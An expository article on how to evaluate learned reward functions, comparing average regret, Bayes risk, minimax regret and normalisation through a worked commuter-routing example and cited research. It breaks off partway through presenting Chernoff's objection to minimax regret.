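# Regret, Worst-Case Regret, Bayes Risk and Calibration as Measures of Reward Learning

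## Reward learning and what its evaluation must decide

Reward learning methods use machine learning to estimate what people want from what they do or choose. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step an agent takes. Engineers use these methods for route planners, robots and chatbots when nobody can write the rule by hand. They then give the estimate to an optimiser, a program that searches for behaviour with a high total reward. Because the optimiser works on the estimate rather than on what people want, somebody has to judge how good the estimate is. The usual score is average regret, the mean shortfall from the best achievable behaviour. The alternatives are worst-case regret, the largest shortfall; Bayes risk, the expected loss given a prior probability for each possible reward; and calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed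 frequencies.

### Rewards, policies and human data

A commuter driving home will serve as the everyday case. At any moment the car is on some road segment (the state), the driver takes a turn (the action), and the car ends up on another segment. The reward function R(s, a, s′) puts a number on that step: minus two for two minutes at a red light, say, or minus three for a toll. A policy is a rule for how to act in each situation, here which turn to take at each junction. The return of a trip is the total reward along it, usually with later steps discounted:

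G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Traffic varies, so a policy earns different returns on different days, and its score is its expected return. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (J. Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) builds the standard theory on these definitions and assumes that the learner knows the reward function from the start. Reward learning drops that assumption. The true reward captures what people want, but nobody can observe it directly. A policy's regret is the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own, both measured under the true reward.

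Human data come mainly in two kinds. The first is demonstrations, which are records of people acting, such as the commuter's past trips. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour, which is still called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for a road network of about 200 million states from 110 million recorded trips.

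Preference comparisons are the other kind. A person looks at two routes and names the better one. Researchers commonly model the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of preferring route 1 to route 2 is

exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)).

If two options have equal returns, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An option whose return is one point higher has a 73 percent chance, and one whose return is three points higher has a 95 percent chance. The learner then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable.

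### Why the data leave several rewards possible

A reward of zero for every step makes every policy optimal, so it fits any set of demonstrations. This is an extreme case of a general problem, which is that many rewards can fit the same data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of all rewards that agree with the data the feasible set. If the commuter drives optimally, the feasible set contains every reward under which the commuter's policy achieves the maximum expected return. Each further piece of data adds a constraint, and the set shrinks to the rewards that satisfy all the constraints, but more than one may remain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined about the reward for a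 range of data sources, even with unlimited data. They showed that demonstrations always leave a good deal undetermined.

Some of this ambiguity does no harm. Measuring delay in seconds instead of minutes multiplies every reward by 60 and leaves the best route where it was. Potential shaping is a less obvious case. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

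Suppose there is no discounting, and a designer gives the car one extra point for every kilometre it moves closer to home and deducts one for every kilometre it moves away. A commuter who starts eight kilometres from home collects eight extra points on every route home, because the points gained and lost on detours cancel, so the ranking of routes is unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that additions of this kind, called potential shaping, preserve the best policy in general. They also showed that any other addition may produce a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. Without the deduction, for example, a car could earn points for ever by circling a roundabout, which is the sort of "bug" they traced to additions of the wrong form.

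*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, although in tasks of variable length such a constant can change which policies are optimal. Suppose each road segment has a reward of −1, and we add two points to each. Two clips of ten segments both gain twenty points, so the difference between them and the Bradley–Terry probabilities stay the same. But each segment now has a reward of +1, so the best policy is never to arrive. Where every task has the same length, the constant is harmless. As Chen and colleagues point out, the corresponding ambiguity for a chatbot is a separate shift for each prompt. That shift does not change the ranking of answers to any one prompt.

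How much ambiguity remains also depends on how people make mistakes, and some patterns of mistakes can reduce it. If a person errs at exactly the rates given by the Bradley–Terry formula and compares stretches of every length, down to single steps, unlimited answers fix the reward of every possible step, because the frequency of errors shows by how much one stretch beats another. A person who never errs reveals only the order of the stretches, which Skalse and colleagues note is not enough to find the best policy where outcomes are random. The first result depends heavily on the error model being right, and real people are unlikely to fit it that well.

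For most of the data sources Skalse and colleagues studied, the remaining ambiguity about the reward does not matter if one wants only an optimal policy for the same environment, but it can matter a great deal in a different one. For example, suppose a drawbridge is down half the time. A reward of plus one for finding it down and minus one for finding it up has the same expected value as a reward of zero for both, so demonstrations cannot distinguish the two. If the operator later keeps the bridge down nine days in ten, the expected reward is 0.8 under the first and still zero under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that where the transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any expected value. The theorem requires rewards that depend on where a step ends, as R(s, a, s′) does.

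Real trips add more ordinary ambiguities. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, consider a driver who bypasses a toll road. The driver may dislike the price, have a child to drop at school, lack a suitable vehicle, not know the road or be avoiding a jam that other drivers caused, or there may be a gap in the GPS record. A flexible enough reward function can fit the bypass whichever of these six explanations is true. Barnes and colleagues found an example in Nottingham, where the map wrongly marked a popular road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Their model learned a large positive reward on the gated segment, which cancelled the error and restored the road. This reward improves routing, but it does not reflect a liking for the gate. If someone corrected the map and kept the learned reward, the segment would presumably look more attractive than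 drivers find it.

According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and plan as if it were the true one. These methods do not estimate how much worse the resulting plan might perform under the true reward.

### What an evaluator can score

Evaluating reward learning can mean judging the learned reward, the policy trained on it, or the method that produced the reward, and each requires different evidence.

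One can compare a learned reward function with the true one without training a policy, for instance by using a reward distance, a number that measures how differently two reward functions rank policies. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) reports a simpler comparison, the trajectory alignment coefficient, which is 1 when two rewards put a set of recorded trajectories in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The paper's stated reason is that training any policy in its environments takes substantial resources and finding an optimal one is infeasible. The coefficient also has the advantage of covering the whole ranking, not only the trajectories at the top.

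A policy is behaviour, and its score holds for the environment in which it was run. Lazzati and Metelli make the choice of what to evaluate explicit by attaching a loss to each use of a learned reward. For planning, the loss is the regret of the chosen policy in the environment where it will act. If the aim is to learn the reward function itself, the loss can be a numerical distance from the true one.

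Learning methods should be tested on a range of problems, because their ranking can change from one problem to the next. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares a new method, R4, with four others on three simulated bodies. R4 had the highest alignment coefficient on a walking task (0.72) and on making a humanoid stand (0.63). On a running task, R4 reached 0.60, while an older method, PEBBLE, reached 0.88. Whether R4 is the better method depends on which tasks count and how one combines the results.

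All these comparisons require knowing the true reward. On a benchmark, the simulator's designers wrote the reward function, and the experimenters hide it from the learner and then use it for scoring. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. For language models, the usual substitute is to count how often a learned reward agrees with human preference labels, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

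The true reward of Google Maps drivers is unknown, so Barnes and colleagues checked how often the highest-reward route exactly matched the one a driver had taken on a trip kept out of training. Worldwide, their model matched 49.6 percent of car trips, compared with 42.8 percent for a baseline that used travel times with hand-tuned penalties. This shows better prediction but is weaker evidence about preferences, and the team concedes that the system will learn some rewards that drivers do not hold. Tran and colleagues make the same distinction. They argue that held-out trips measure prediction for the same population on the same network, while testing whether a method has recovered the preferences requires either data with known parameters or an actual intervention, such as a new toll or a closed road.

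### The usual test and its two failures

The standard procedure on benchmarks is to learn a reward from human or simulated data, train a policy on it, run that policy, and add up the true reward it receives. Subtracting this total from the best achievable return gives the regret. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and trace it back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. The method is appealing because it measures the behaviour that will affect people, but it can make a learned reward look better or worse than it is.

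A false negative occurs when the learned reward is right but the optimiser fails. Training by trial and error is unreliable, and a low score does not show whether the reward or the optimiser was at fault. Repeating the training helps somewhat. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), where language models write reward functions for simulated robots, the experimenters trained once with the random seed used during the search for a reward and four more times with fresh seeds, then ran each final policy in 128 simulated copies with random starting conditions. They did the same with the simulator's default reward. If a reward succeeds on only one seed, the success was probably luck. If the default reward fails as well, the optimiser is suspect. But a sound reward will still look bad if the optimiser fails on every seed.

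A false positive is more serious for safety, because the test does not reveal it. Gleave and colleagues give a minimal example with three states an agent can reach. People prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A above C and C above B. For the commuter, let A be the motorway, B the ring road and C a lane through a village. As long as the motorway is open, the trained policy takes it and has zero regret. If the motorway closes, a car following the same reward takes the lane, the option people like least.

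More seeds or more trips along the motorway would not have exposed the mistake, because they provide evidence only about A. One question comparing B with C might have exposed it, and so might a test with the motorway closed. Some researchers do test in an altered environment, but they have to guess what to alter. Evaluating on a held-out set of labelled examples instead of a trained policy does not remove the problem. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) observe in *STARC* that such a set can validate the learned reward only on its own distribution of cases, and that optimising the reward necessarily moves the agent away from that distribution.

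### Three policies and two possible rewards

Several rewards can therefore score zero on the usual test, so choosing a policy is a decision under uncertainty. The smallest useful example has two rewards. Suppose that, given the human data, R1 is the true reward with probability 0.9 and R2 with probability 0.1. This distribution over rewards given the data is called a reward posterior. The letters now stand for three policies, and the entries are their expected returns.

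| Policy | Return if R1 is the true reward (probability 0.9) | Return if R2 is the true reward (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 |
| B | 8 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 |

Both columns use the same units. Multiplying R2 alone by ten would not change the best policy under R2, but it would change how heavily a loss under R2 weighs against a gain under R1. Even with the units fixed, the criteria select different policies.

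## Average regret and Bayes risk

Policy A minimizes average regret. If R1 is the true reward, A has the highest return, 10, and the regrets are 0 for A, 2 for B and 8 for C. If R2 is the true reward, C has the highest return, 1, and the regrets are 11 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With weights of 0.9 on R1 and 0.1 on R2, the mean regrets are 1.1 for A, 1.9 for B and 7.2 for C.

This average is over two possible true rewards. Published averages are often over something else, or over several things at once, and the meaning of the number depends on what is being averaged over.

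### What the average runs over

A mean regret alone does not tell a reader what kind of cases were averaged, and the same mean can have different consequences for different kinds. Suppose a mean regret of 1.1 comes from ten cases, nine with no regret and one with a regret of 11. If the cases are training runs, one run failed and an engineer can discard it. If they are starting points, only people who set out from the tenth get a bad route, but they get it every day. If they are sets of human data, a designer who collects only one set has a one in ten chance of getting the bad policy. If they are possible true rewards, every trip is fine or every trip is bad depending on which reward is true, so the loss does not average out over more trips.

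Most experiments average regret over several things at once. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of choosing which demonstration to request next in gridworlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. It averages regret over starting squares, then over 16 random instances, most of them with freshly drawn rewards and terminal squares. On a 10-by-10 board with two possible starting squares, the paper's best new method reached zero regret by the fiftieth request and clearly beat an older method, ActiveVaR. On an 8-by-8 board where every square was equally likely to be the start, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods. A single mean over both boards would have hidden this difference. The starting squares may not explain all of it, because the boards also differed in size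 and in how noisy the demonstrator was.

An average over environments needs weights, and equal weights can still favour one kind of environment. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) points out that a test set may contain many slight variants of one domain, which then counts for more than a domain that appears once. For example, if a route planner is tested on nine city centres and one mountain road, all weighted equally, city centres get 90% of the weight in its average score.

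*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* reports both the average and the maximum over ten training runs. The maximum is reasonable for someone who needs one good policy and can discard the other nine. Someone who wants a reward function that others can train on should also care about the runs that failed, which the average includes.

Even a single learned reward can call for an average, because several policies may be optimal for it without being equally good under the true reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* describes, as an alternative to its own measure, the mean true return of all the policies that are optimal for the learned reward. For example, every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere. If R1 is the true reward and A, B and C are the only policies, their mean return is 6.7 and their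 mean regret is 3.3, although the regret would be zero if the optimiser happened to return A.

### Loss, risk and Bayes risk

The standard vocabulary for such averages comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it from 1939 onwards in works such as *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949). Translated to reward learning, it has four parts:

- The loss L(R, π) says how bad policy π is if R is the true reward. Here the loss is the regret.
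- A decision rule δ turns human data D into a policy δ(D). A reward learning method together with its optimiser is such a rule.
- The risk function is the expected loss over the data that people with reward R might produce: risk(R, δ) = E[L(R, δ(D))], for each fixed R.
- The Bayes risk averages the risk function over a prior, a probability distribution over rewards held before the data arrive: Bayes risk(δ) = Σ P(R) · risk(R, δ).

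Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, stresses that Wald evaluated procedures in advance, by what they would do with every possible data set. The risk function needs no prior and gives one number for each possible reward instead of a single score. Studies of learners that act while they learn sum regret over time and make a similar distinction. For example, *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) separates the regret on one fixed problem from the "Bayes regret", its average over a prior.

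The posterior of 0.9 and 0.1 in the running example could have come from one question that distinguishes R1 from R2, which start out equally likely. The commuter answers it correctly nine times in ten. If the answer favours R1, the probability of R1 becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and A has the highest expected return. If the answer favours R2, the probability of R2 becomes 0.9, and C has the highest expected return at 1.1, ahead of B at 0.8. The table compares the rule that follows the answer with two rules that ignore it.

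| Decision rule | Risk if R1 is true | Risk if R2 is true | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after an answer for R1, C after an answer for R2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| Always B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always A | 0 | 11 | 5.5 |

If R1 is true, the first rule chooses wrongly one time in ten and loses 8 points when it does, so its expected regret is 0.8. No rule using this question has a lower Bayes risk. Without the question, the best choice is B. Compared with that choice, using the answer lowers average regret by 0.55 points, so asking is worthwhile if the asking itself loses less than that. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, extended the theory to problems where one decides after each observation whether to take another, and proved that Bayes solutions exist for them.

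### Why one prior ranks alike by regret and by return

Write J(R, π) for the expected return of policy π if R is the true reward. For any single distribution over rewards,

E[regret of π] = E[max J(R, π′) − J(R, π)]

= E[max J(R, π′)] − E[J(R, π)],

where the maximum runs over all available policies π′. The first term on the second line does not contain π. It is the expected best return, the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest mean regret is always the one with the highest expected return. In the example the expected best return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. The expected returns are 8 for A, 7.2 for B and 1.9 for C, the mean regrets 1.1, 1.9 and 7.2, and each pair sums to 9.1. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, state the same result for decision rules, so it covers Bayes risk as well.

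Average regret is no more cautious than expected return, although the word "regret" may suggest otherwise. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, because returns are linear in the reward, the policy that minimises mean regret is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. Two posteriors with the same mean therefore lead to the same choice, however much they differ in spread. A one-in-ten chance of a regret of 11 adds 1.1 to the average, as does a one-in-a-thousand chance of a regret of 1,100.

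A policy with the lowest mean regret can also be suboptimal under every candidate reward. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with three actions. One returns 0, and the other two return +50 and −100, but the learner does not know which is which. The safe action has an expected return of 0 and a regret of exactly 50. Either gamble has an expected return of −25 and a mean regret of 75. The safe action is therefore better on both measures, even though one of the gambles is certain to have a higher return. The mean regret of the best choice also measures something that expected return does not, which is the value of learning the true reward before acting. That value is 50 points here and 1.1 in the commuter example.

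### Several priors and different comparison policies

The argument assumes that the expected best return is constant, but it can vary when there is more than one prior. Suppose the evaluator specifies only that R2 has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and judges each policy by its least favourable probability in that range. The lowest expected returns are then −8 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.1 for C, which favours C. The highest mean regrets are 9.9, 1.9 and 7.2, which favours B. As Lim and Park explain, the difference arises because the expected best return changes with the prior. It is 9.1 at one end of the range and 1.9 at the other. Minimax regret, which uses no prior and favours the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, can disagree with expected return for the same reason.

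Average regret also depends on the comparison policy, which can be the best policy for each case, as above, or the single policy that does best on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that, for an average over environments, both comparisons give the same regret if the policy can observe which environment it is in. If it cannot, the case-by-case regret is larger by an amount the paper calls irreducible regret. The same applies to a commuter's car that cannot observe the true reward. The best single policy is A, which averages 8, so the shortfalls are 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 6.1 for C. Adding the irreducible regret of 1.1 to each gives the earlier mean regrets. The ranking is the same either way, but one study could correctly report a regret of 0 for A and another 1.1.

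Mean regret can rank policies wrongly when their regrets are calculated against different sets of policies. If a study includes only B and C, B is the best policy under R1 and one point short of the best under R2, so its mean regret is 0.1. In a second study that includes all three policies, A has a mean regret of 1.1. Comparing the two figures would favor B, although A has the higher expected return.

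### How normalisation changes the ranking

Regret grows with the scale of the reward function, so rewards with large values would dominate an average over many random rewards for no good reason. *STARC* (Skalse et al.) therefore divides the regret by the gap between the best and worst achievable returns, so the result always lies between 0 and 1.

This can reverse a choice. Let R2 have probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, and let A, B and C be the only policies. The gap is 8 under R1 and 11 under R2. Plain mean regret prefers B, at 1.8 against 2.2 for A, whereas normalised regret prefers A:

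A: 0.8 × 0/8 + 0.2 × 11/11 = 0.200

B: 0.8 × 2/8 + 0.2 × 1/11 = 0.218

Dividing by the gap has the same effect on the ranking as changing the prior so that each reward's weight is proportional to its probability divided by its gap. R2 has the wider gap, so its share of the weight falls from 20 percent to about 15 percent. A is the better choice whenever R2 has less than one sixth of the weight (about 17 percent), so normalisation changes the better choice to A.

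Whether to normalise regret before averaging depends on the rewards' units. If both rewards are in minutes, an 11-minute loss is worse than an 8-minute one, and normalising discards that difference. If the units are arbitrary, a plain average is meaningless, so the rewards must first be put on a common scale. One way is to treat the worst outcome under each reward as equally bad, but this is a judgement about how much each possible preference should count.

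The result also depends on which policies define the gap. Adding a policy D that drives in circles and returns −10 under either reward does not change the other policies' plain regrets, because D is never the best. But it increases the gap under R1 from 8 to 20, even though nobody would choose D.

| Policy | Mean regret | Normalised over A, B and C | Normalised over A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
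| A | 2.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.218 | 0.098 |
| C | 6.4 | 0.800 | 0.320 |

Adding D makes B the winner again. *Absolute Ranking* (2024) describes this problem in benchmarks for optimisation algorithms, where adding or removing a third algorithm can change how two others compare. Reward learning experiments can have the same problem. To allow for differences in scale and difficulty between random boards, Bajgar and colleagues divided the regret on each board by the average regret of all the compared methods over the first 32 steps. This cannot change the order of the methods on a single board, but it changes how much weight each board gets when results are combined, and those weights depend on which methods are compared.

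*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a widely used test bed of Atari games, notes a further drawback of scaling by the competitors' own scores. On the game Venture, the best program received a perfect 1.0, although no program came close to a human player. Using the whole range of achievable returns, as Skalse and colleagues do, avoids both problems but requires finding the worst achievable policy as well as the best one.

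### The argument that a low average is enough

An evaluator who reports a low average regret and concludes that the learned reward is good enough relies on an argument of roughly this form:

1. The cases in the average resemble the cases in which people will use the system, and occur about as often.
2. Losses in different cases are in the same units, so one can add them up.
3. Common small gains may make up for a rare large loss.
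4. Therefore the policy with the lowest average regret serves people best.

One objection to premise 1 is that test cases tend to come from the places where data are easy to get. Bajgar and colleagues observe that the risky situations in which reliable behaviour matters most may be rare in natural demonstrations. The frequencies may also change after deployment. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for relying on untenable assumptions to carry results over to new conditions. The defender can answer that the problem is with the weights and not with averaging, since anyone who has the regret for each case can recompute the mean with better frequencies. That is a fair answer for the cases that were tested, but reweighting cannot account for a case whose regret nobody measured.

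Premise 2 is easy to overlook because losses can be added whether or not it holds. When the losses fall on different people, adding them assumes what Manski calls interpersonally comparable welfares, which preference data do not supply. Suppose two drivers mind a delay equally, but the attentive one picks the faster of two routes 95 percent of the time and the distracted one picks it 73 percent of the time. A learner that uses the same Bradley–Terry formula for both will infer a difference of three points between the routes for the attentive driver and one point for the distracted driver. A sum of regrets will then count the attentive driver's delay three times as much.

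The reply is that refusing to put numbers on trade-offs does not remove them. Manski gives the example of choosing between watching a patient at risk of illness and treating aggressively, where the right decision depends on how bad the illness is compared with the side effects. A planner that serves many drivers trades off their interests whatever it does, and explicit weights can at least be criticized. This seems right, but it only supports adding up losses with weights that somebody has defended, and most reported averages come with no such defense.

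Premise 3 matters most for safety. A simulation in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) shows this kind of offsetting. A learned policy repeatedly faces one of many situations, and people either reward it for carrying out a task there or do not. After 20,000 generations, its mean regret was about one fifteenth of the lowest that a fixed linear policy could reach. In 60 of the situations, people never reward the task, so carrying it out is a violation. In 20 of those 60, on the run examined in the paper, the learned policy still committed violations more often than the best-fitting fixed policy. This was mostly due to lack of experience, and the gap should narrow with more of it, but the mean regret did not show where the violations were.

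Uncertainty about the true reward makes offsetting harder to defend. If R1 or R2 were drawn independently for each of policy A's 100 trips, the total return would almost certainly be close to 800, and the good trips would offset the bad ones. But the commuter has one set of preferences, so the total is 1,000 if R1 is true and −1,000 if R2 is. In the second case, the gains that offset the losses in the designer's calculation never occur.

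A defender of averages can accept all this and reply that the reward, not the criterion, should reflect how serious a loss is. If −10 understates how bad the outcome is, the reward should be −1,000. A's expected return is then −91, and minimising mean regret rules A out without any special rule for rare disasters. This works in principle, but in reward learning the magnitudes come from human data, and data on rare disasters are the scarcest. An evaluator who distrusts those magnitudes may prefer a criterion other than the mean. Manski mentions quantiles, which have drawn little attention in decision theory, and Bajgar and colleagues aim for a policy whose regret is small with high probability.

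### Dependence on the prior

The same human data can lead to a different policy under a different prior. In the earlier example, the commuter answers a single question correctly nine times in ten. If R2 had a prior probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, an answer for R1 would make the two rewards equally likely. The mean regrets would then be 5.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 4 for C, so the designer should choose B instead of A, which was the choice under the original prior.

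More data usually reduce this influence, but not between rewards that the data cannot tell apart. By Bayes' rule,

P(R1 | D) / P(R2 | D) = [P(D | R1) / P(D | R2)] × [P(R1) / P(R2)].

If each possible data set has the same probability under both rewards, the first factor on the right is always 1, so the ratio of the posteriors always equals the ratio of the priors. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects feedback in several environments with different dynamics to narrow this ambiguity, since each environment can rule out rewards that the others cannot.

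A wrong prior can also persist because the learner chooses its own data. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) contrasts this with passive learning, where the effect of the prior typically fades. A route planner with a strong prior that a road is slow will not send anyone down it, so it never collects the data that could correct the prior.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) bounds how much reward Thompson sampling can lose by using the wrong prior. Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis from the posterior at each step and acts as if it were true. Over H steps, the loss is at most 2 × H² × TV × B, where TV is the total variation distance between the wrong and correct priors (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event) and B is the largest possible gap between the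 average rewards of two actions. With TV = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 2 points over ten steps. Over fifty steps it is 50 points, which is the most any method could lose, so the bound provides no information at fifty steps or more.

A wrong prior does more harm when it is more confident. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) calculates the least exploration that a learner needs to recover from a prior that favours the wrong option, and finds that it grows with the logarithm of the odds the prior gives that option over the right one. If a prior over three options puts 90 percent on a wrong one and splits the rest evenly, those odds are 18 to 1. At 99.9 percent they are 1,998 to 1, and the logarithm rises from 2.9 to 7.6. That increase is mild for a learner that can keep experimenting, but more serious in the paper's own example of drug dosing, where each experiment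 is done on a patient.

### Dependence on the model of human choice

Bayes' rule also needs P(D | R), the probability that people with a given reward would produce the data. This is a model of human behaviour, and it can be wrong even if the prior is right. Suppose the commuter is tired and answers correctly only six times in ten, while the designer still assumes nine in ten. The designer calculates a Bayes risk of 0.95 for following the answer. The actual expected regret is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 if R1 is true and 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 if R2 is true, or 3.8 on average. Always choosing B, whatever the answer, would have given an average regret of 1.5.

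In the usual model, the rationality coefficient β sets how reliably people choose the option with the higher return. It multiplies the returns in the Bradley–Terry formula, so raising β from 1 to 4 raises the chance that people choose a route one point better from 73 to 98 percent. Bajgar and colleagues assume that the learner knows β, as is common. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects to using one fixed β for all comparisons of chatbot answers and proposes lowering it where a cognitive bias is likely to have affected the judgement.

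Some errors do not fit any value of β. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a shopper who cannot judge a cheaper package on its merits and buys the flashy one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that people value flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the human's feedback for the worst possible under the true reward and shifts its estimate towards the opposite reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that, in random problems and a driving simulation, wrongly assuming the standard model hurt inference far more than irrationality that the learner knew about.

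Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Ordinary human mistakes are presumably less targeted than these adversarial biases. They also found assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, which they consider the more important result. But a designer would have to check that the assumptions hold before relying on this bound.

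### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians accept this dependence but reply that other methods have it too and conceal it. The reference site Bayesian Statistics summarises Wald's complete class theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, every decision rule that no other rule dominates is a Bayes rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules. In the commuter example, B is the best choice if R2 has a probability between 1/6 and 6/7. A designer who picks B without giving a probability is acting as if R2's probability lay in that range.

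Lim and Park extend the point to minimax rules, which under suitable conditions are Bayes rules for a "least favourable" prior. They also show that this prior depends on the criterion and the available options, and need not reflect what the decision maker believes. The fact that a choice agrees with some prior is therefore no reason to hold that prior. A stronger argument for the Bayesian approach is that a plan that is optimal under one prior before the data arrive remains optimal afterwards, which is not generally true with a set of priors.

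Bayesians can also try to repair the model instead of abandoning it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close the cup comes to bystanders. The resulting posterior is reliable about the laptop on the table but misleading about the bystanders. The method keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the features the person attended to, resets the neglected features to complete uncertainty, and asks questions about those. In simulation, this beat the standard starting distribution by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few questions. The method must correctly detect which features the person neglected, so detection errors can still leave the robot with a misleading posterior.

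Manski's advice to judge a decision rule by how it performs across all the states one considers possible, not only those in the model used to derive it, also applies to Bayes risk. The commuter's designer would therefore calculate the risk at six correct answers in ten as well as at nine, and check how far the probability of R2 can move before the choice changes. A is best below 1/6, B between 1/6 and 6/7, and C above 6/7, so a rough probability is often enough. These thresholds assume that the true reward is R1 or R2. A reward that the designer left out has a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data will raise.

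## Worst-case regret and the dispute over it since Savage

A designer who has no defensible probability for R2 cannot calculate a mean regret, but can still ask how badly each policy might do. For this situation, Wald proposed the minimax rule, which chooses the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. Manski quotes him as writing, cautiously, that a minimax solution "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution" when the experimenter has no prior. If the loss is the negative of the return, Wald's rule becomes maximin, which picks the option whose lowest possible return is highest. The lowest returns are −10 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so maximin picks C.

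### From the worst return to the worst regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard J. Savage called this rule "ultrapessimistic" and complained that in some cases no amount of relevant evidence would stop its user from acting as if in complete ignorance. The commuter example has this defect. Suppose the designer can first ask the question that the commuter answers correctly nine times in ten. If R2 is true, C returns 1 and every other policy returns less. Either answer may come up, so a plan that uses A or B after one of them has an expected return below 1 under R2. Always choosing C guarantees 1. Maximin therefore selects C whatever the commuter answers, and would do so even if the commuter were right 999 times in a thousand.

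Savage's remedy was to apply the worst case to regret instead of to the return.

| Policy | Lowest return | Regret if R1 is true | Regret if R2 is true | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Minimax regret picks B, which is within 2 points of the best available policy whichever reward is true. It also uses the commuter's answer, because following that answer lowers the worst expected regret from 2 to 1.1.

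Regret leaves out whatever the choice cannot affect. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) considers a planner who must decide how much electricity generation to build in Britain. In one possible future, homes are heated with hydrogen, and the country has to pay for hydrogen infrastructure whatever the planner builds. If that cost is large enough, that future alone determines the maximin choice, even if the options hardly differ there.

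Another reason to prefer regret in reward learning is that preference comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Suppose all trips are the same length and such a constant raises every return under R2 by 20. The lowest returns would become 10 for A, 8 for B and 2 for C, so maximin would switch from C to A, but the regrets would not change.

Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing all six costs independently between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax cost and 0.329 under minimax regret. Picking the option with the lowest average cost across the two scenarios would give 0.325, so minimax regret loses little here by ignoring the probabilities. It would presumably lose more if one scenario were much likelier than the other.

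Savage thought that regret escaped the charge of ultrapessimism. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, disputes this with an example in which minimax regret is ultrapessimistic in Savage's sense and the ordinary minimax rule is not. According to Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, the charge is that a decision maker might ignore even extensive information. Manski reports that the econometrician Jörg Stoye found such a case for minimax regret in 2009. Suppose patients differ in a trait that varies continuously, such as blood pressure, and the planner assumes nothing about how a treatment's effect changes with it. No patient in the trial had exactly the blood pressure of the next one to be treated, so minimax regret ignores the trial altogether. A route learner that allows each road's reward to be unrelated to every other road's would probably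 ignore the data from other roads when judging one that nobody has driven.

### Chernoff's objection

In 1954 Herman Chernoff, also a statistician, published an objection to minimax regret that he considered very serious. As an argument it runs:

1. The presence of an option that a reasonable criterion does not choose should not affect its choice among the others.
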